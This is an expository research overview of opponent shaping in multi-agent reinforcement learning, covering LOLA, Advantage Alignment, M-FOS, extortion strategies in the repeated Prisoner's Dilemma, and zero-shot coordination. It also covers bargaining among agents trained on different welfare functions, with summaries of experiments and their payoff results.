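
The gradient that leads a naive learner to defect leaves out the effect of the learner's behaviour on what its co-player learns. Opponent shaping adds that effect. An agent that shapes is still selfish, with no share in anyone else's reward, but it chooses its actions or updates partly for their influence on the co-player's learning. ("Opponent" is the field's habitual word, even where the co-player is a partner.)

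In a long Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may cooperate with probability a after its co-player cooperates and with probability b after its co-player defects. A naive co-player learns to cooperate only if a exceeds b by more than one half. The agent can therefore choose a and b to control whether a naive co-player learns to cooperate or defect.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the agent and its co-player, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ at the current θ₂. A LOLA agent first predicts the co-player's next naive step, which is η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and then changes θ₁ to raise V₁ as it will be after that step. For small steps the update is

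change in θ₁ = α ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where α is the agent's own step size and η the step size it assumes for the co-player. With many parameters, the second term becomes a product of a vector and a matrix.

A naive learner's update consists of only the first term. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy, and the second derivative measures how much the agent can alter the co-player's next learning step by changing its own policy. Their product is large when the agent can push the co-player's learning in a direction that benefits the agent.

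A small example shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q regardless of history, and a = b = q = 1/2 at the start. The first term is −1/2 for both a and b, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and each situation arises half the time. The agent's payoff rises by 2 per unit increase in q. The gradient of the co-player's payoff with respect to q rises by 2 per unit increase in a and falls by 2 per unit increase in b. The shaping term is therefore +4η for a and −4η for b. Under naive learning, both a and b fall. A LOLA agent instead raises a if η is above 1/8, and lowers b faster than a naive learner would. It therefore starts to reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does.

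Foerster and colleagues tested this on agents with a memory of one round and a discount factor of 0.96. The scores here are 3 higher than theirs, to match the payoffs in earlier sections. In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and earned 1.94 per round, compared with 2 for full cooperation. Naive pairs played tit-for-tat 21 per cent of the time and earned 1.02. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 66 per cent of the time and earned 1.83. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, while naive agents took coins regardless of colour.

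Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with naive learning. The table gives the score per round of the agent in each row.

| | Naive co-player | LOLA co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| LOLA learner | 1.72 | 1.96 |

A developer gains by choosing LOLA whatever the rival developer chooses, whereas training on a shared reward only moved the dilemma from the agents to their developers. But LOLA's advantage depends on information that the rival developer would have to supply.

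### The limits of LOLA

To compute the second term, a LOLA agent needs its co-player's parameters, reward and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tried doing without the parameters by having each agent fit a model of the other to its observed moves. The share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour dropped from about 80 to about 60 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable because many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. LOLA's second derivatives are also noisy when an agent estimates them from play, and looking more than a few steps ahead quickly becomes impractical.

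LOLA also runs into problems when both agents use it, because each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents acting on the assumption that their co-player will comply. This assumption can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the other loses 1, and a crash loses each driver 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which works against most learners because they then swerve, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. LOLA has trouble in bargaining games too.

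If an agent assumes that its co-player also uses LOLA, that co-player would be wrong about the agent, and each correction to the assumption creates the need for another. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, showed that this series of corrections does not always converge, even in simple games. They instead trained a pair of neural networks to produce the two agents' updates, and penalised the networks whenever one update was not the right response to the other. The resulting agents reached near-optimal total payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and coped with a wider range of step sizes, but did not find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that agents that are consistent in this way can still move away from stable outcomes of the game, a fault that earlier researchers had mainly blamed on LOLA's inconsistency.

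### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a co-player without imagining its parameter updates. The method works with advantages. The advantage of an action is the return it brings minus the return the agent can expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment uses a modified advantage,

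A*(t) = A₁(t) + βδ × [Σ δ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all k < t] × A₂(t),

where A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the advantages of the agent and its co-player at step t, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets records how well the agent has done so far compared with what it could expect, with recent steps counting for more. The sign of the extra term depends on this record and on what the current action does for the co-player:

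| The agent's record so far | Current action helps the co-player | Current action hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Positive: action becomes more likely | Negative: action becomes less likely |
| Worse than expected | Negative: action becomes less likely | Positive: action becomes more likely |

The agent learns to return favours and to retaliate against bad treatment, although Duque and colleagues did not program it to reciprocate. They assumed that the co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. If the co-player benefits the agent and the agent responds by benefiting the co-player, the co-player's original action becomes more valuable to the co-player. A co-player that learns from its returns will then repeat that action, so a selfish agent gains by reciprocating.

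In the Prisoner's Dilemma, take two agents that cooperate at random half the time. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its co-player. The co-player's previous move gave the agent 1 more than average if it cooperated and 1 less if it defected. If that move is the only part of the history counted, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + βδ² after the co-player cooperates and −0.5 − βδ² after it defects. Once βδ² exceeds 0.5, the agent learns to copy the co-player's previous move, which is the tit-for-tat strategy. The agents trained by Duque and colleagues learned policies close to tit-for-tat, on average over ten seeds.

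Duque and colleagues also tested their agents outside self-play. In the Coin Game, they froze the trained policies and matched ten seeds of each algorithm with ten seeds of the others. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit them. In a seven-player version of Harvest, five copies of an agent played alongside two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained at length to exploit the setting scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. Each score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

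Advantage Alignment still needs the co-player's reward during training to compute A₂. When Duque and colleagues tested it in a negotiation game, they made both players' valuations public so that the method wouldn't have an unfair edge over the ordinary learners. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a guarantee of stability. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so in theory the extra term has no effect on a pair that starts there.

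Later work has extended the method to other settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version for more than two players, which adds up the co-players' advantages, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

### A whole course of learning as one long game

LOLA looks only a step or so ahead in a co-player's learning, which may involve thousands of updates. Model-free shaping treats the whole learning process as a single long game. In M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, each move of the long game is an entire repeated game. After each repeated game, the co-player updates its policy and the shaping agent picks its own policy for the next. The shaping agent's reward is its total over 100 such rounds. Any standard reinforcement learning or evolutionary method can then search for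 a good strategy for the long game. The agent does not need to know the co-player's learning rule, because it sees the rule's effects during training. It did see the co-player's current policy in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it saw only past play.

M-FOS is much better than LOLA at exploitation. Against a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it scored 2.49 per round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation. The naive learner scored 0.86, less than it would have got from mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy that made cooperation just worthwhile for the naive learner, which adjusts gradually and so always lagged slightly behind these changes.

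LOLA did only slightly better than the naive learner, scoring 0.91 to M-FOS's 2.27. Foerster and colleagues had found that a more elaborate gradient-based agent gained nothing against LOLA, but they had warned that a different kind of search might find a weakness. Lu and colleagues found such a weakness with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects policies. When M-FOS was trained with policy gradients in the same set-up, it and LOLA each scored almost 2.

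Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, mostly with policies like tit-for-tat, and earned 1.99 each. Their training began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with copies of the agent. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because training copies directly with each other was unstable and depended heavily on the starting policies.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified the design. Their agent, Shaper, is one recurrent network whose memory carries over from one game to the next while the co-player learns. It can therefore respond both to the co-player's latest actions and to how the co-player is changing. In a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player 21.5, while naive learners without a shaper earned about 5.6 to 7. In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.6 and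 its co-player lost 3.4. Shaping can thus leave a naive co-player far better or far worse off, depending on the game.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. A strategy is called extortionate if it makes the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple, larger than 1, of the co-player's gain. Such a strategy can make cooperation only just worthwhile for the co-player.

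With the payoffs used here, an extortioner can enforce a multiple of 2 by cooperating with probability 0.8 if the co-player has just cooperated and defecting if it has just defected. If the co-player always cooperates, both cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds and the extortioner defects alone in the rest. The extortioner then averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and the co-player 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which are gains of 1.2 and 0.6 over the 1 that each gets when both defect. If the co-player cooperates at random half the time, the scores are 1.6 and 1.3, and if it always defects, both get 1. The co-player earns more the more it cooperates, but the extortioner's gain over 1 is always twice the co-player's.

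A naive learner facing this strategy will therefore learn to cooperate. In simulations, Press and Dyson let a co-player improve its score in small steps, and it ended up cooperating fully every time. The extortioner can take only a limited amount, because the co-player does better by defecting if the extortioner returns cooperation less than half the time. As the rate of returned cooperation approaches one half, the extortioner's score approaches 2.5 and the co-player's falls toward 1.

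A co-player that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner's policy is fixed. Press and Dyson compare the co-player's choice to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

Two extortioners do badly together because, with the strategy above, each player's gain would have to be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Sooner or later both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again. Either could earn 1.6 rather than 1 by cooperating unconditionally with the other, so if both are still learning, each has a reason to become more cooperative.

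### How extortion turns into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) built a three-step explanation of cooperation on this observation. They tested the steps in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 32 seeds.

Learning-aware agents, which observe their co-players over many updates, first trained against naive learners. They learned to extort them, even when they started out defecting unconditionally. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both became cooperative.

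Finally, they trained learning-aware agents in a group that also contained naive learners. Games against naive learners moved the learning-aware agents from mutual defection towards extortion, while games against one another moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Together, the two kinds of games produced stable cooperation between the learning-aware agents. Without the naive learners, the group stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe another learning, so none could discover that reciprocity changes what others do. Constant defection is an equilibrium in that group, but not in the mixed group, where an agent gains by starting to shape the naive learners.

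This account also helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled co-player stays close to the real one, and both pressures act on the agent. With many steps, the modeled co-player drifts away from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and did poorly when they looked many steps ahead. They then froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and paired it with a new naive learner. The policy extorted the learner, so the pairs had done poorly because both agents were trying to extort each other.

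In the same work, Meulemans and colleagues propose a practical learning rule. Real learners update from a batch of many games at once, so a single move by the shaping agent has a tiny effect on the co-player's next update. But that update changes the co-player's behaviour in every later game of the batch, and the small effects add up. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game relative to the later ones. When they trained the same recurrent network in the same mixed group, using five seeds, the M-FOS rule led to defection, while their own rule, which weighs the two correctly, led to cooperation. Their agents also cooperated with one another in a two-player version of Cleanup, dividing the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with other rules. Naive co-players, however, had to do most of the cleaning.

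Variety among learners may also help agents cooperate without any shaping. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that purely selfish gradient learners, which normally end up defecting, can reach cooperation in a population whose members learn at different speeds, with no change to the ordinary learning rule.

### Learning within a single game

The methods of Lu, Khan and Meulemans all need two kinds of agent, naive ones that update often and learning-aware ones that update rarely and watch. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Marissa Weis and colleagues at Google dropped this division. A policy with memory can adapt to its co-player within one game through in-context learning, so to the co-player it behaves like a very fast naive learner. Its parameters change slowly between games, so the same agent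 can also learn to shape others. Weis and colleagues predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would then be enough for cooperation, as long as training gave the agents a reason to adapt.

Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner played half of its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A learner had to work out from the moves which kind of co-player it had. Since the number of rounds was fixed, backward induction would in principle lead to defection in every round, but Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

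They tried two learning algorithms. One was naive learning with a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the course of the game, used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifted the agent's choices towards moves that did well in simulation. The learners came to cooperate with one another under both algorithms and across 10 seeds.

Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. When the learners played only other learners, they ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the fixed strategies stayed in the pool but the agents received a description of their co-player at the start of each episode. The researchers argue that an agent that already knows what it is facing does not need to read its co-player's moves and adapt to them, so it cannot be extorted, and the process that leads from extortion to cooperation never starts.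 The test without fixed strategies is slightly less clean for the predictive algorithm, because Weis and colleagues also changed the games on which they pretrained its network, but the policy-gradient agents, which had no pretraining, defected as well.

Weis and colleagues also examined the mechanism step by step. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its co-player and settle on a best response within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 1.9 per round under the predictive algorithm and about 2.25 under the policy-gradient one, on the payoff scale used here. When two extortioners then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within episodes and from one episode to the next. Under the policy-gradient algorithm, some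 pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the seed.

### Would agents from separate populations cooperate?

The learners in the main experiment were scored with the same partners they trained with. Cooperation emerged reliably within a population across ten seeds, but agents from different runs were never paired. The result therefore counts as self-play under the definitions used for self-play and cross-play.

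There is reason to expect some of the cooperation to carry over. These agents have no labels to rely on and have met a very wide range of fixed strategies, so they should be able to recognise a stranger that reciprocates. They should also be hard to exploit by crude means, since they have learned to defect against constant defectors.

But the ability to tell co-players apart could also hinder cooperation with strangers. Few random strategies reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. As a rough guide, if the probabilities a and b are drawn at random, a exceeds b by more than one half only one time in eight. So the learners often defected against co-players that did not look like reciprocators. Partway through training, they also began games with one another by trying to extort, and cooperated more as the episode went on. If two populations develop different openings, each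 may mistake the other's for a random strategy and defect, much like the greeting policy and the permanent retaliator.

One part of the study resembles a meeting between separately trained agents, and it did not end in cooperation. The frozen agent had never encountered its extortioner in training, but the extortioner had trained against it for as long as it needed. A company that releases a model with fixed parameters puts it in the same position, because a rival can train against the model without the model adapting in response. Mutual extortion led to cooperation only when both agents could keep updating their parameters.

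Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could freeze the agents from the ten runs, pair each with those from every other run, and then pair agents trained with different algorithms, as Duque and colleagues did in the Coin Game. The results would also depend on whether the two populations had trained against the same distribution of fixed strategies, and separate developers would have no particular reason to choose the same one.

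Larger groups pose a separate difficulty. Most of these experiments involve two players. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which develops another method based on reciprocity, explains that it also uses only two because a player then knows who defected and can punish that player alone.

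## Conflicting conventions and ideas of fairness between separately trained agents

Two agents that have each learned to cooperate can still fail to cooperate with each other because they learned different ways of doing it. This happens even when both want exactly the same thing. Most research has studied that simpler case, called zero-shot coordination, in which agents train separately and then play together without any chance to talk or retrain first.

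### Arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and both earn 1 if they pull the same one. Since no lever stands out, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9. Strangers do better to pull that lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. But agents trained together through ordinary self-play will learn to pull one of the other nine, which earns them 1. Different pairs may settle on different levers, so agents from two such pairs earn only about 0.11 on average when they play each other.

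The same failure appears in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They share a score of up to 25 points for playing cards in the right order, and can give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents scored 23.97 on average with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

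Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which changes the partner an agent practises with. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. In each training game, the agents see different random relabellings. If an agent has learned to pull the third lever, its partner's "third lever" may now be any of the nine that pay 1, so they seldom match. The lever that pays 0.9 stays the same under every relabelling. Only conventions that do not depend on arbitrary labels therefore earn a high reward. In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty players from a board game club also scored higher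 with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play needs the list of symmetries in advance, and it does not remove every private code. Agents could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because that code still works when the colours are swapped. Developers must also agree to use the method, though they apparently need not program it the same way. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated separate teams by varying implementation details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. Eleven of their versions learned to play the cooperative game Yokai competently. Agents from these versions scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

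In Hanabi, a simpler method has outperformed the specialised ones. Many reinforcement learning methods give agents a small bonus for acting randomly, so that they keep exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, which increased two-player cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45 and four-player cross-play from 0.31 to 24.10, while self-play scores hardly changed. They proved that, for an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, so separate runs cannot end in different conventions. After training, each agent takes the action it rates highest. The method fails when a good plan requires the partner to make almost no errors. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was too large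 for the agents to learn effectively.

Unfamiliar situations, as well as clashing conventions, can lower cross-play scores. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and receive the same reward for each dish they deliver. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on a layout called Counter Circuit. The agents scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then trained agents that still practised only in self-play but began each episode in a situation taken from games between agents that had not trained together. Cross-play rose to 140. Much of the original gap arose because the agents had not learned how to respond when a partner moved or timed its actions a little differently.

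Gessler and colleagues therefore designed kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can pay to press a button that reveals it, or communicate for free through a private code, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Wrong deliveries cost points. These are the average scores in one of the simpler kitchens:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
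| Self-play from varied starting situations | 156 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent against varied partners. The developer first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies from earlier in their training, so the population includes beginners as well as experts. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole population, whose members use different codes. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in this kitchen but scored only between 1 and 23 in the other five. A larger population might have helped. Developers can also vary the environment instead of the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that training on many kitchens led to better cross-play than training with many partners, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve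 Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two approaches.

### Conventions among language models

LLM agents can use the meaning of words to coordinate. Ten levers that are interchangeable to a reinforcement learner may have names that make one the more obvious choice for a language model. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions where players succeed by giving the same answer without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

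A shared vocabulary can also make an arbitrary convention look natural. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light scores zero on average, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees the pair 5 points.

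Several strong models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, since the first action would usually go with the first option, while GPT-5.2 thought an active signal would naturally mean dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, although its copies had no consistent code to rely on. Greater capability has not reliably solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did, while more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

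Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short instruction to avoid any signal that a different, equally good signal could replace. The agents now removed the wall consistently. As with Other-Play, developers would have to agree on a principle but not on a policy. The instruction also made agents too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have worked out a code as they played.

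In these games any convention works as long as everyone follows it, so developers who discovered a clash would have no reason to argue about which one to adopt. They would have a reason to argue in a bargaining problem, because each convention favours someone.

### Bargaining problems and welfare functions

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version:

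| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to the same concert is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal, whichever concert it is. A welfare function, which scores outcomes by the payoffs of all players, can choose between them. The friends could also toss a coin that both can see and let it decide for them. Three common welfare functions then recommend three different outcomes:

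| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared fair coin decides | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach has the highest sum of payoffs, while Stravinsky has the highest minimum. The fair coin has the highest product: if a coin picks Bach with probability p, the product of the expected payoffs is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. All three functions are impartial, meaning that exchanging the players' payoffs does not change the score.

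Impartiality rules out some demands. If one equilibrium gave the two agents 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second would have a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. Stastny and colleagues note that no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. In a symmetric game, where one equilibrium gives the agents 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, choosing between the equilibria with a fair coin is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Reasonable developers are therefore most likely to disagree when the game is asymmetric.

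Even developers who choose the same function may disagree because they measure rewards on different scales. Dividing Row's rewards by four does not change Row's preferences, but the payoffs become 1, 1 for Bach and 0.5, 2 for Stravinsky. The sum is now highest for Stravinsky and the minimum is highest for Bach, while the product is still highest for the fair coin.

Researchers have built agents around different bargaining rules. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes a negotiator that aims for the egalitarian solution, while *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is based on the product of the players' gains. Bargaining problems also arise inside larger games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language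 models based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a proof for a small map on which two players border the same neutral province. An efficient equilibrium can give the province to either player, and each player wants it.

Suppose Row's developer trains on the sum and Column's on the minimum. Row chooses Bach, Column chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0. If both had used the same rule, either one would have given Row at least 2 and Column at least 1. If the developers swap rules, both agents still get 0, even though each now chooses the concert that the other prefers. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, because the agents were trained independently on inconsistent welfare functions. It differs from defection because neither agent gains from the mismatch. Punishment is of little use here because the co-player already gets 0.

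### Testing agents with different welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues compared cross-play in four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems: the Bach or Stravinsky game above and a new version of the Coin Game. In the new version, two coins appear at a time. The players must reach the Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more, so an egalitarian rule sometimes lets the other player take a Disagreement coin.

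They used two learning algorithms. The first, LOLA, anticipates a co-player's next learning step and has no explicit welfare function. The second adapts the conditional agent of Lerer and Peysakhovich, which punishes departures from cooperation, so that its cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function instead of only the sum of rewards. Some agents trained on the sum and others on an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

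To avoid favouring one idea of fairness in the results, Stastny and colleagues calculated a normalised score. For each welfare function w under study, they computed

(w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best possible result) − w(failure))

and kept the highest value. If the functions are the sum and the minimum, going to Bach together scores 5/5 = 1, going to Stravinsky together scores 2/2 = 1, and going to different concerts scores 0. A pair thus gets full marks for satisfying either function perfectly.

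Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when the agents used the same welfare function, and much lower when they used different ones. LOLA agents were not given a welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Agents from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

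In the asymmetric Coin Game, pairs of conditional agents scored 0.82 when both used the sum and 0.95 when both used the inequity-averse function. When they used different functions, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player used which. This is probably because an agent using the sum punishes its partner for taking Disagreement coins, which it treats as defection. If the player who benefits less from the Cooperation coin uses the sum, that player does not take Disagreement coins, so there is nothing to punish.

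The evidence from LOLA is weaker in this game because nearly all its runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers classed the runs that ended slightly closer to the highest total as utilitarian, and these caused little additional failure. They also discarded some runs, including conditional agents that had trained on the sum in Bach or Stravinsky but learned the egalitarian outcome. Discarding these runs made the contrast between rules cleaner than it would be among all the trained agents.

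### Agents that can change norms

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened in the game. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving the conditional agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference. If its co-player appears to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set. If the co-player appears to be defecting, the agent punishes it as before. The agent checks for a different norm first, so it does not punish a co-player merely for having another idea of fairness.

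Suppose two agents both accept the sum and the inequity-averse function. If they start with different ones, both draw again. Each pair of draws matches with probability one half, so they need two attempts on average. Once they match, neither has a reason to draw again. More generally, if the agents accept m and n functions and have k in common, the chance of a match at each attempt is k/(mn). The agents will therefore agree eventually unless k is 0, which is the only case in which the algorithm fails. Agreement can still be slow, since two agents with ten functions each and one in common would need 100 attempts on average.

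In the Bach or Stravinsky experiments, pairs with at least one function in common came close to the best attainable payoffs. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the sum, and to 0.91 when either the other agent or both agents were flexible.

### Why flexibility makes an agent exploitable

A flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. If Row accepts either concert but Column insists on Stravinsky, Row keeps drawing until it chooses Stravinsky too, and earns 2 when it might have earned 4. The table shows the average payoffs after the agents settle, assuming two flexible agents are equally likely to end up at either concert.

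| | Column accepts either | Column insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A developer does better with a stubborn agent if the rival's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the rival's is stubborn. This is a game of Chicken between the developers, so norm-adaptive agents do not remove the bargaining problem. They give developers a reason to accept more than one norm, since two stubborn agents both get nothing, but each developer still wants the other to give way.

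The tradeoff applies beyond this algorithm. Suppose Column's policy comes from an equilibrium in which both always go to Stravinsky. Row earns 2 in that equilibrium, so by definition no Row policy can earn more than 2 against this Column policy. By the same reasoning, Column can earn at most 1 against a Row policy from the Bach equilibrium. When these two policies meet, Row therefore gets at most 2 and Column at most 1, which is each player's lower payoff from the two equilibria. They could reach this limit by meeting at each concert in a third of the rounds and missing each other in the remaining third. For either to do better, at least one policy would have to stop being in equilibrium with its own kind, which means that some co-player could exploit it. Agents can also end up well below the limit of 2 and 1 if they respond to every departure with permanent punishment.

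*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets two goals for agents with different notions of fairness: resisting exploitation and keeping cooperation from breaking down. Agents cannot fully achieve both, so a developer has to decide how much risk of deadlock to accept in exchange for protection against stubborn rivals.

### Unknown rewards

These experiments assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, and the conditional agent still needs this information after deployment. A company may have good reason to misstate its own agent's rewards. Under the sum rule, for example, Column could claim that Stravinsky is worth 4 to it instead of 2. This would raise the apparent total for Stravinsky to 6, and the rule would choose it over Bach. Stastny and colleagues also assume that both developers have the same correct model of the environment. They write the list of welfare functions and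 the procedure for switching between them by hand.

Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, relaxed part of this assumption for agents with shared goals. Each agent sees a slightly wrong description of the game, and the agents have common knowledge only of what kinds of games and errors to expect. Agents that trained on many such games coordinated well with new partners. This leaves open the harder case, where partners have different goals and may have reason to lie about their rewards.

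### Language models in bargaining problems

Studies of LLM agents in bargaining games have mostly used the models' existing preferences instead of training the models on opposing welfare functions. In scenarios structured like Bach or Stravinsky, *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that models that could not communicate chose the same option 47 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

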